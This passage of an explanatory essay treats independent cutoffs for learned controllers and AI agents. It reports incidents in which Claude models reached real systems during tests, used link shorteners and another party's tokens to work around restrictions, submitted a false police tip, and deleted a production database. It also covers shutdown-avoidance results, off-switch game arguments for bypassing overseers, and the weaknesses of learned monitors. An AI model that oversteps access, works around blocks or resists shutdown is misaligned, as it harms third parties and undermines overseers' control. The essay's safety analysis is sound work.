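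Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the original argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They concluded that measuring reliability statistically would take an impractical amount of testing. They also rejected two alternatives, extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers fix errors, and running several separately written programs on the assumption that they fail independently. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly found scientific support only for fairly modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was more optimistic, arguing that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

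### Can simulation and proof reduce the hours?

Supporters of controller assurance reply that testing does not have to provide all the evidence, and that simulated hours are easy to accumulate. The last stage of training for InnoCube's network covered a billion simulated seconds, or about 280,000 hours. A hundred times as much would be nearly 30 million hours, which a large computer cluster could easily run.

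Those hours count only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause failures. InnoCube's simulator did not reproduce several faults in the reaction wheels, which sometimes ignored commands for up to 20 seconds after starting. In one series of seven turns, the satellite took 66 seconds on average to settle, against 34 seconds in simulation. The network still worked despite these faults, and its final accuracy was about as good as predicted. But a simulator that is wrong by nearly a factor of two about ordinary behavior such as settling time cannot support a claim about events that happen once in ten million hours.

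Proof can reduce the testing burden in a different way. Suppose engineers prove that a controller is safe in conditions that make up 99.9 percent of its operating time. The remaining risk lies in the other 0.1 percent. The controller can then fail once in 10,000 hours of those rare conditions and still meet the overall target, and showing that takes only 30,000 hours of testing in them. Normal operation would take 30 million hours to include 30,000 hours of them, so engineers have to create the conditions on purpose. They also have to be right about the 99.9 percent figure and the model behind the proof. If they create the rare conditions in a simulator, they are relying on it where it is likely to be least accurate.

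A third calculation adds a simple second device. Suppose testing shows that the learned controller fails at most once in 10,000 hours, which ten machines could establish in about four months, and engineers are 99.9 percent sure that the design of a separate cutoff contains no fault. Multiplying one in 10,000 by one in 1,000 gives a combined rate of one failure in ten million hours. This is easier to defend than multiplying two failure rates, because a cutoff with no design fault cannot share one with the controller. Engineers still have to allow for the cutoff breaking down, and 99.9 percent confidence is hard to justify for anything but a very simple device. The calculation also counts against replacing the cutoff with assurance, because the amount of testing is practical only with the cutoff in place.

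## Stopping AI agents that act through robots and networks

A general AI model, such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, can attempt almost any task described in words. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, carrying out each action the model proposes and returning the result so the model can propose the next. Each proposal is a tool call, which might move a robot arm, send an email or rent a server.

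Engineers could have written a precise rule for Nauka that the thrusters must not fire for long while the module is docked. They can't write a complete set of such rules for a general agent, because the same email or arm movement may be helpful in one task and harmful in another. But they can limit each actuator regardless of the task. For example, a motor drive can cap an arm's speed, and a bank can refuse payments above a set amount. For a general model, an independent cutoff is a device or service outside the model that can limit or close one of its channels, and whose settings the model cannot change.

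### Robots with a language model as planner

In March 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics-ER, a version of Gemini that analyzes a scene and plans a robot's actions. According to the announcement, developers can connect it to each robot's low-level safety controllers, which avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep the machine from tipping over. These controllers have to suit the robot's weight, reach and motors, so a general planner cannot replace them.

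Speed is another reason to keep them separate. International safety rules for robots that work near people set a minimum distance at which the robot must start to stop. Leaving out margins for measurement error, it is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b

where v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, t_r the system's reaction time, t_s the time the robot takes to stop, and b the distance it covers while stopping. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, and the robot moves at 1 metre a second and stops in 0.3 seconds, covering 0.15 metres. With a safety scanner that reacts in 0.1 seconds, S is about 0.9 metres. If the robot had to wait five seconds for a language model to think, S would be almost 14 metres, which is longer than most rooms.

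Some developers' descriptions don't make clear whether a robot's safety systems are separate from the AI model. Google DeepMind's September 2025 announcement of Gemini Robotics 1.5 says the model's safety features include triggering on-board safety systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. A collision system that acted only when the model triggered it would not be an independent cutoff. Collision avoidance usually runs all the time, so the wording is probably imprecise, but a buyer should ask whether the system works without the model.

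The lower layers may also be neural networks. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, described a two-layer design called Helix in February 2025. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and a smaller network controls the upper body 200 times a second. In January 2026 the company added a third network, which replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code and handles balance and whole-body movement 1,000 times a second. Because this bottom layer is also learned, engineers still need fixed limits on force and speed underneath it.

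Boston Dynamics' developer documentation for Spot, its four-legged robot, describes a stop that does not depend on the planner. The motors have power only while a stop program, typically on an operator's tablet, keeps checking in with the robot. If the check-ins stop, the robot sits down and cuts motor power. This is a watchdog timer for the link to the operator. But if a developer runs the check-ins automatically on the same computer as the planner, they detect little beyond a failed computer or a lost connection.

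Two-legged robots are harder to stop because they fall over when their motors lose torque. Agility Robotics announced in March 2025 that it had added a separate safety controller and a category 1 stop to its two-legged robot Digit. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a halt, then cuts the power.

Limits on force and speed don't prevent harmful actions that are slow and gentle, such as handing someone the wrong medicine or putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. Developers rely mostly on the planner to avoid these. Google DeepMind tests its models on a set of such hazards called ASIMOV. When it introduced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in April 2026, it reported that the model had become better at following rules such as not handling liquids or not lifting more than 20 kilograms. The robot's drives could also enforce the weight limit if the planner failed to follow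 it, but they could not enforce the rule about liquids, because a cup of water and a cup of sand put much the same load on a motor. A simple physical barrier can sometimes help. For example, a locked medicine cabinet would prevent the robot from handing someone the wrong medicine.

### Cutting the channel instead of stopping the model

A software agent has no motor to disconnect, but it acts through channels that other people's equipment controls. Someone can close those channels while the model keeps running.

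| Channel | Where people can cut it | What the cut does not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | A firewall on a separate machine | Messages and files already sent |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens | The service that accepts them | Changes already made with them |
| Spending | The bank or cloud provider | Payments that have gone through |

Stopping the model is in some ways less effective than revoking the agent's credentials. The agent may have scheduled a job for midnight, started a program on a rented server or passed work to a second agent, and all of these can continue with the same credentials after the first model stops. Revoking the credentials stops every program that depends on them, including ones nobody knew about. It is also more selective. A popular model may be working for millions of people at once, and switching it off because one agent misbehaved would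 be a false trip for everyone else using it.

The cutoff is independent only if the agent cannot operate it. An agent with administrator rights over the firewall could restore a blocked connection, perhaps just because it mistook the block for a fault. The people who control the cutoff therefore need accounts separate from the agent's, and ideally a separate way of reaching the firewall or service.

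An agent's access token can also keep working after someone revokes it, because many services check the token's signature and expiry date without confirming with the issuer that it is still valid. A 24-hour token may therefore work for up to 24 hours after it is revoked. If tokens last 15 minutes, the agent loses access unless they keep being renewed, as with a watchdog, so people can cut it off within 15 minutes by refusing to renew them.

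Spending limits can have the same gap as a timer that limits the length of each thruster firing but not the number of firings. A limit of 50 dollars per payment allows any number of payments. A limit of 50 dollars a day is better, but it still allows 1,500 dollars of spending in a month when nobody checks the account, so capping the loss requires a limit on total spending.

Cutting a channel partway through a task can itself cause harm. An agent moving a company's records to a new system may have deleted half of the old ones, and an agent paying wages may have paid only half the staff. Database designers solved part of this problem decades ago with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or are all cancelled. If an agent's work fits into transactions, cutting it off at any moment leaves the records consistent, but work that spans several companies' systems rarely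 fits.

A cutoff cannot recall information that an agent has already sent. Once an email reaches the recipient's server, the sender can ask for its deletion but cannot enforce it. Copied data is a worse problem, because a copy is as good as the original and nobody can prove that no other copies exist. At 100 megabits a second, an agent could copy a 10-gigabyte database in about 13 minutes, so a cutoff after one minute would stop more than nine tenths of it. But a password fits into a single message, and an agent could send one before the cutoff acted. The owner can make a stolen password useless by changing it, which isn't possible with a patient's medical history.

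In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. A software package from the tests was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Taking it down prevented further downloads but did not affect the systems that had already run it.

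The prompts in these tests told the models that they had no internet access, which was false because nothing blocked their network connection. The earliest incidents dated from April, according to Anthropic. The company began reviewing its records on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, roughly three months after the problem began.

For actions that nobody can undo, a delay or a check before they take effect is better protection. A mail server can hold an agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a bank can hold a large payment until a person approves it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check for the company's tests. A classifier, a program trained to sort actions into categories, looks for attempts to escape the test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call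 before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

The classifier is in the right place because it acts before anything leaves the system. The block is simple, but the classifier that triggers it is learned, so nobody can test it fully. After a false trip, researchers can just run the test again, so Anthropic can make the classifier sensitive, which would be harder for a hospital or a bank.

In evaluations that Anthropic ran inside its own sandbox tooling, which is software that isolates a program from other systems, its review found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach outside resources. Models did use settings that people had misconfigured, but this did not compromise any outside systems. In these evaluations, human mistakes in setting up the sandbox were a bigger problem than flaws in the sandbox itself.

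### A false tip that took 72 days to find

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes a further set of cases. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than those it had disclosed earlier.

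Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page gave no description. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

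ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, the day it also met with them, which probably explains the difference. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not noticed the tip because it went to spam and never reached the investigators, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. An ordinary spam filter may therefore have prevented the worst of the harm.

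When detection takes 72 days, a switch that works in a second is no better than one that takes an hour. With Nauka, Houston had a warning within minutes but no switch to shut off the thrusters. A space station that starts to turn is obviously in trouble, but problems with software agents are harder to detect, partly because much of what they do, such as submitting a web form, looks normal.

The model's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Web browsers normally use one type of request to fetch a page and another to submit a form. A filter outside the model that allowed the first and blocked the second would have stopped an ordinary form submission like this one, even if nobody had foreseen that the model might submit a murder tip. The filter would also have blocked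 some harmless searches, and it would have missed changes on badly designed sites that alter their records when someone fetches a page.

Revoking Claude's own credentials would have done less in the other cases. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to contact the server behind it. Because the tokens belonged to someone else, only a limit on which servers the model could reach, or better protection of the tokens by their owner, would have prevented this.

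Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a simple channel cutoff that people must reset. The company had to move some public evaluations offline or stop running them, and a model's skill on a saved copy of the web may differ from its skill on the real one. Disconnecting the network is still an easy safe state to reach here because tests can be postponed, whereas it would stop the business of a customer whose agent answers orders all day.

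Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every case described when it tried them. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the company already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic also assessed the harm itself, and an official at Transluce, an AI oversight lab, responded to the disclosure by calling for independent verification.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This can defeat a cutoff even without harmful intent. A thruster controller does not look for a way around an open relay, but an agent may treat a blocked web address as one more obstacle to its task. A good cutoff for agents should therefore block the other routes too, or end the task when triggered.

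### The off-switch game

A firewall works without an agent's cooperation, as long as the agent cannot reach the controls. Some researchers have asked whether designers could also build agents with no reason to interfere. The Jerusalem Post reports that some models have acted to avoid being shut down in simulated tests, though Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported no evidence of this in real deployments at the time.

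In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues reduced the problem to a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and it is uncertain what U is. It has three options:

1. Take the action at once, bypassing the human. On average this is worth E[U], the expected value of U.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. Propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

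A human who knows U and never errs will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as much as either alternative.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot instead waits for a perfect overseer, who blocks the action when it would do harm, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore does better with a working off switch, because the human knows something that it does not.

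The result changes when the overseer makes mistakes. If the overseer decides wrongly 40 percent of the time, good actions go ahead in 60 percent of cases and bad ones in 40 percent. Waiting then yields 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 3.2, which is less than the 4 from acting at once, so a robot acting only in the human's interests would bypass the switch. With an error rate of e, waiting yields 8 − 12e, which exceeds 4 only if e is below one third.

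A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes, as the same calculation with other probabilities shows.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, perfect overseer | Wait, overseer wrong 40% of the time | Waiting pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 2% |

This is a problem for developers who hope that better models will defer more. A model that gets better at judging its actions becomes more confident in them, while its human overseers stay about as accurate as before. A model that is 99 percent confident should wait only for an overseer who is wrong less than one time in fifty. If its confidence is misplaced, it will bypass the switch when people most need the switch to work.

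People may do better than a flat error rate suggests, because big mistakes are usually easier to spot than small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this by setting the chance that a human permits an action at 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, the overseer would wrongly stop the good action 27 percent of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12 percent of the time. Waiting would be worth about 5.4, so the robot should wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot may hold, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

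The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes avoid being switched off. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20, and only the robot can see which. The human's best policy is to always allow the action, which yields 4 on average. If the robot instead acts when the value is +10 and switches itself off when it is −20, the average is 8, so it has nothing to gain from asking the human. Many agents will be in this position, because they read thousands of pages that their overseers never see.

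The off-switch game concerns a robot whose estimate of what people want is roughly right. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that if programmers make an error in how the robot represents human goals, it can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems that shut down correctly under weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module works. The argument for a relay is similar. The off-switch game gives a good reason to build uncertainty into an agent, but the agent still needs a switch that works when its reasoning is wrong.

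### Learning from interruptions

An agent could also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching earns a higher reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and whenever it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside.

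Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching outside and 6 for sorting inside, so it should go outside. If half of its trips are interrupted and an interrupted trip earns nothing, going outside earns only 5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in, which nobody intended. It doesn't need to form any view about its off switch to learn this. In a different warehouse, the same kind of rewards could teach a robot to block the path of the person coming to interrupt it.

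Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Reinforcement learning programs often keep an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. Two well-known rules differ only in that target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ the new situation and γ a discount on later rewards. The maximum is over every action the robot could take next.
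- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next.

When the person carries the robot in, Sarsa counts the forced return as the next action, and the value of going outside falls towards 5. Q-learning uses the best available action, which was to keep fetching, so the value stays near 10. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that a small change to Sarsa's rule makes it safely interruptible too. The proof requires that interruptions still leave the robot enough chances to explore every situation.

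The safe interruptibility result covers much simpler learners than today's agents. Developers often train large models with methods that learn from the actions taken, as PPO did in the spacecraft docking experiments, so the guarantee does not carry over automatically. Scoring a run as a failure because somebody pressed stop teaches the model that stops are bad. Developers can mostly avoid this by leaving such runs out of the training data. Safe interruptibility concerns only what an agent learns from being interrupted, so it does not cover an agent that works out from general knowledge that a stop would keep it from finishing its task.

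### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by interrupting the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The obligations for these systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU agreed amendments that year that postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

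The article's mention of a safe state is a strength because it makes providers think about what happens after the stop. A recruitment system can halt with little harm, but a system that balances an electricity grid cannot simply switch off. The article also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. In terms of the off-switch game, these measures lower the overseer's error rate.

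The requirement is weaker on independence. It applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and it does not require the stop to work when the system fails to respond. A button that sends a message to the misbehaving program could arguably satisfy it, although a frozen computer like Clementine's would not respond to the message. It also requires only a stop that a person can use, not an automatic one, so it depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. A general agent that browses the web or answers email is not high-risk merely because it can act, so Article 14 does not require it to have a stop button unless its developer or user puts it to one of the listed uses.

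## Where the views part, and how far Nauka is evidence

Supporters of cutoffs often have in mind a machine like a docked module, where there is little reason to leave out a relay, while critics think of a rocket in flight, where a relay adds another way to lose the rocket. Most of the dispute depends on five properties of the machine and its cutoff, which engineers can check for a particular machine. How much we can learn about AI from an accident with a Russian space module is a separate question.

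### Safe states and how long they last

A nuclear reactor is the usual example of a machine with a safe state. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes Sizewell B, a British plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. But radioactive decay keeps producing heat after the shutdown, at first about 6 percent of full power, so the reactor is safe only as long as its cooling works.

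How long a machine can stay stopped is therefore a more useful question than whether it has a safe state. Nauka could probably have stayed docked with its valves shut for weeks. An airliner has no comparable option. For aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby analyse a simple monitor that triggers a recovery procedure.

For a given machine, the two sides could settle the matter by listing how long it can stay stopped in each phase of operation, then stopping it to check. This is easy to test with a software agent. Engineers can let the agent work on a copy of a company's records, cut its access at 1,000 random moments and look for damage. If they find none, the chance that a cut does harm is probably below 0.3 percent, provided the copy resembles the real system.

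### Dangers that a simple sensor can detect

A hardware cutoff on Nauka would have needed only a clock and a docking switch to detect the danger. Critics doubt that a general AI agent's harmful actions can be detected so simply, because they can look like its useful ones.

In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that PocketOS's founder complained that the hosting company's interface let a single call erase a storage volume and its backups without confirmation. A rule requiring a second person's approval to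 erase a live volume would have covered this case, and a computer can enforce that rule without understanding what the agent is trying to do.

Other dangers are much harder to pick out. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic (2026) searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar cases. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records that showed simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed these records and found the four incidents the company already knew about, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Fewer than one flagged record in a million was a serious case. The first pass worked well for narrowing the search, but a cutoff that tripped on the same signs would have stopped millions of harmless tasks.

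The same sign would have worked very well as a trigger inside the tests. The models were not supposed to have internet access there, so any connection to a public address meant something was wrong. A simple measurement often becomes informative once engineers restrict what the machine is supposed to do, much as thruster firing is alarming only when a module is docked.

Engineers can test whether a simple cutoff suits a particular system by checking whether one threshold separates records of normal work from records of known accidents. If the two overlap heavily, the cutoff will either miss accidents or trip constantly during normal work. The test is weaker for new kinds of harm, which are not in the records.

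### How independent the cutoff really is

Suppose two protections each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. Reliability engineers usually allow for shared causes with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of failures that strike both protections at once. If each protection fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is

((1 − β)p)² + βp

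With p at 0.01 and β at 5 percent, the probability of a joint failure is 0.00009 + 0.0005, or about six in 10,000. That is about six times what it would be if all failures were independent, and most of it comes from the 5 percent of failures that are shared.

Five percent may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They recommend values of 11 to 20 percent, depending on the type of equipment, compared with the 5 to 7 percent assumed in a standard industry handbook.

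| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 5% | 6 |
| 12% (shutdown valves) | 13 |
| 20% (fire dampers) | 21 |

Results varied considerably between installations, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment. An average β is therefore a poor substitute for examining a particular system's construction and maintenance.

Whether shared failures make a system more or less reliable depends on how its components are arranged. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) works out the effect for two arrangements of AI components. If every component has to work, failures that coincide make the system more reliable than separate ones would, because they fall on fewer occasions. If one component is a spare for another, coinciding failures make the system less reliable. A controller and its cutoff are arranged in this second way.

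Some developers want to use one AI model to check another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models, including the older GPT-4o, on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Newer models' errors may be no less correlated, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

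An obvious remedy is to pick the checker from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

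p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When the researchers used one simple method to read the judgements from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second method, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

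The formula helps explain why. If both checkers are wrong 20 percent of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Making each checker wrong only 15 percent of the time, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces them to 6.8 percent. If a checker from another family is even a little less accurate, that can easily cancel the benefit of its being different. These experiments were about judging written claims, and a relay has little in common with a language model, so the results are much stronger evidence against learned monitors than against hardware cutoffs.

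Littlewood and Rushby offer a way around the problem for very simple devices. Two complex programs tend to fail on the same demands because some demands are harder than others. But if the second device is simple enough, engineers can ask how likely it is to contain any design flaw at all. Call the first channel A and the simple one B:

1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
2. Leaving aside worn or broken parts, B can fail only if its design has a flaw.
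3. B either has a flaw or doesn't, whatever demand comes next, so knowing that A has failed does not make a flaw in B more likely.
4. The chance of a system failure is therefore at most the chance that A fails times the chance that B has a flaw.

Sizewell B's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and its makers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If engineers put the chance of a flaw in the hard-wired second system at one in 1,000, the two together fail at most once in a million demands.

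People rarely know either number for certain, and their doubts about the two tend to be correlated, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also recognise in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. Suppose an assessor thinks the builders were equally likely to have been careful or careless. If they were careful, A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw. If they were careless, the figures are one in 100 and one in 10. Multiplying the two averages gives about 2.6 system failures in 10,000 demands, but the correct average is 5, because carelessness makes both parts less reliable.

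Engineers can test whether a cutoff is independent by disabling the controller, its power supply and its sensors one at a time and checking that the cutoff still works. They should also trace what the cutoff and the controller share. PocketOS's backups, for example, sat on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot, so a command that erased the volume erased the backups too.

### Acting in time

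A cutoff is in time if detecting the fault, deciding to act, sending the command and waiting for it to take effect together take less time than the harm takes to occur. People tend to measure how long the first three steps take but assume a duration for the fourth.

SpaceX's first full Starship launch, on 20 April 2023, is a warning about the fourth. The rocket strayed from its path and its onboard safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only "after an unexpected delay", according to a Federal Aviation Administration letter quoted by MyRGV, a Texas news site. SpaceX's chief, Elon Musk, said instead that the command itself came about 40 seconds late (Insurance Journal, 2023). The difference matters because a late command calls for a better trigger, while a delay after the command calls for a more powerful way of breaking up the rocket. The FAA letter is probably more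 reliable, since it followed a full investigation, and it lists the safety system among those needing corrective work. MyRGV later reported that the system triggered under the flight safety rules on the second flight.

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. No person could have noticed, understood and stopped it in that time, so a manual stop button would not have helped. Slowing the harm is sometimes easier than speeding up the cutoff. If the hosting company had kept deleted volumes for 24 hours before erasing them, the staff would have had a day to react.

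Speed was less of an obstacle in Anthropic's security tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching could have ended any of them by hand. But the company didn't find the earliest known incident, from January 2026, until August, after its first search had missed it. A faster switch would have made no difference, as with the false police tip.

The dispute over timing is the easiest of the five to settle, because engineers can create the fault on purpose and time the sequence until the physical effect ends. A test that stops timing when the command goes out would have passed a system like Starship's.

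### The price of false trips

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, points out that IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants, requires engineers to specify the highest acceptable false-trip rate for each safety function. Engineers often neglect this and concentrate on missed trips. False trips stop production. They also reduce safety, because operators lose trust in the device and may bypass it, and because people make mistakes when restarting a plant.

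If two out of three sensors must agree before the machine stops, Ye gives the false-trip rate as

6(1 − β)²λ²M + βλ

where λ is each sensor's false-trip rate, M the average time to repair a faulty sensor, and β the shared fraction again. With one false trip per sensor in 10,000 hours, ten hours for a repair and β at 5 percent, the system trips falsely about once in 180,000 hours. Nine tenths of those trips come from shared causes, so adding a fourth sensor of the same kind would help very little.

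Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on what each outcome costs. As a rule, a cutoff pays when

runaway rate × share caught × loss averted > false-trip rate × cost of a false trip

Suppose a controller runs away once in 100,000 hours, the cutoff catches 90 percent of runaways, and each catch prevents 1,000 times as much harm as a false trip causes. The cutoff then does more good than harm as long as it trips falsely fewer than 9 times per 1,000 hours. If a false trip does as much harm as a runaway, which is roughly true for a rocket during its climb, the limit falls to 9 false trips per million hours, slightly below the runaway rate of 10 per million.

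Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics may be about how much worse a runaway is than a false trip. Imagine a cutoff with one false trip per 1,000 hours. One engineer expects a runaway every 5,000 hours and another expects one every 500,000. If a runaway is 1,000 times as bad as a false trip, the cutoff is worth installing whenever runaways happen more than once in about 900,000 hours, so both engineers should install it. If a runaway is only ten times as bad, the threshold is one in 9,000 hours, and only the first engineer should install it. Since nobody has a good estimate of how often a new learned controller runs away, it is usually more productive to argue first about how bad each outcome would be.

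Under the same rule, if better training and proof cut the runaway rate to one in ten million hours, the tolerable false-trip rate in the first example falls by the same factor of 100. A crude cutoff that was worthwhile on an early controller can therefore become a net burden on a later one.

The rule doesn't account for operators bypassing the cutoff or for how the costs are divided. Nine false trips per 1,000 hours is about 79 a year, and few operators would tolerate that even if the rule favored the cutoff. If they bypass it nine tenths of the time, nine tenths of the net benefit is lost, and more if they bypass it mainly during unusual operations. An operator who pays for every false trip but bears only 1 percent of the loss from an accident also sees a cost ratio of 10 instead of 1,000, and may rationally decide against a cutoff that would benefit society as a whole. This is a good reason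 for regulators to set the requirement.

### What a conventional accident can show about AI

Nauka ran conventional software, so the thruster firing was equally likely whether learned controllers are almost perfect or very unreliable. The accident therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how often learned controllers fail.

The accident is stronger evidence about the people and procedures around a controller. An experienced space programme docked a module whose thrusters could fire before anyone could disarm them. CBS News reported that controllers were still waiting for a pass over Russian ground stations when they learned that the thrusters had stopped. The lesson is that engineers should connect and test a cutoff before they arm the actuator.

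This lesson applies fully to AI because it doesn't depend on what is inside the controller. The mistake was repeated in Anthropic's security tests, where models ran without the released versions' safeguards on a network that people wrongly believed was closed. According to the company's account of its security work, it did not deploy the classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen until after the incidents. Teams that deploy AI agents usually have less experience with hazards than space agencies do, so if anything the lesson applies more strongly to them.

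Faults in learned controllers are hard to trace, which also strengthens the case for a cutoff that works whatever the cause. Anthropic searched its models and training data for the source of the poor reasoning behind its incidents and found no single root cause.

### Errors about the situation

If Sergei Krikalev was right, Nauka's control system was operating as though the module were still flying freely. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar error in Anthropic's incidents, repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was working in a simulation while it was acting on real systems.

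Nauka's system may never have received word that it had docked, whereas Mythos 5 discounted plenty of evidence that it was acting on a real system. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when researchers showed individual pieces of that evidence to separate copies of the model, the copies read 79 percent of them as signs of a real system, compared with 1 percent in the model's reasoning during the incident. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points partway through the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before until the evidence was unambiguous.

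A second, unreleased model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was on a complete replica of the internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped the attack. However, it continued the attack in most re-runs started from points in the same record, so its decision to stop was partly luck.

A reliable docking signal to the flight computer might have been enough for Nauka. That remedy is weaker for a controller that can explain the signal away. With such a controller, the information has to go directly to the cutoff. For example, latch contacts can be wired to a relay, or a firewall can block outside connections during every test, regardless of what the model believes.

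### Limits that Nauka had and an agent may lack

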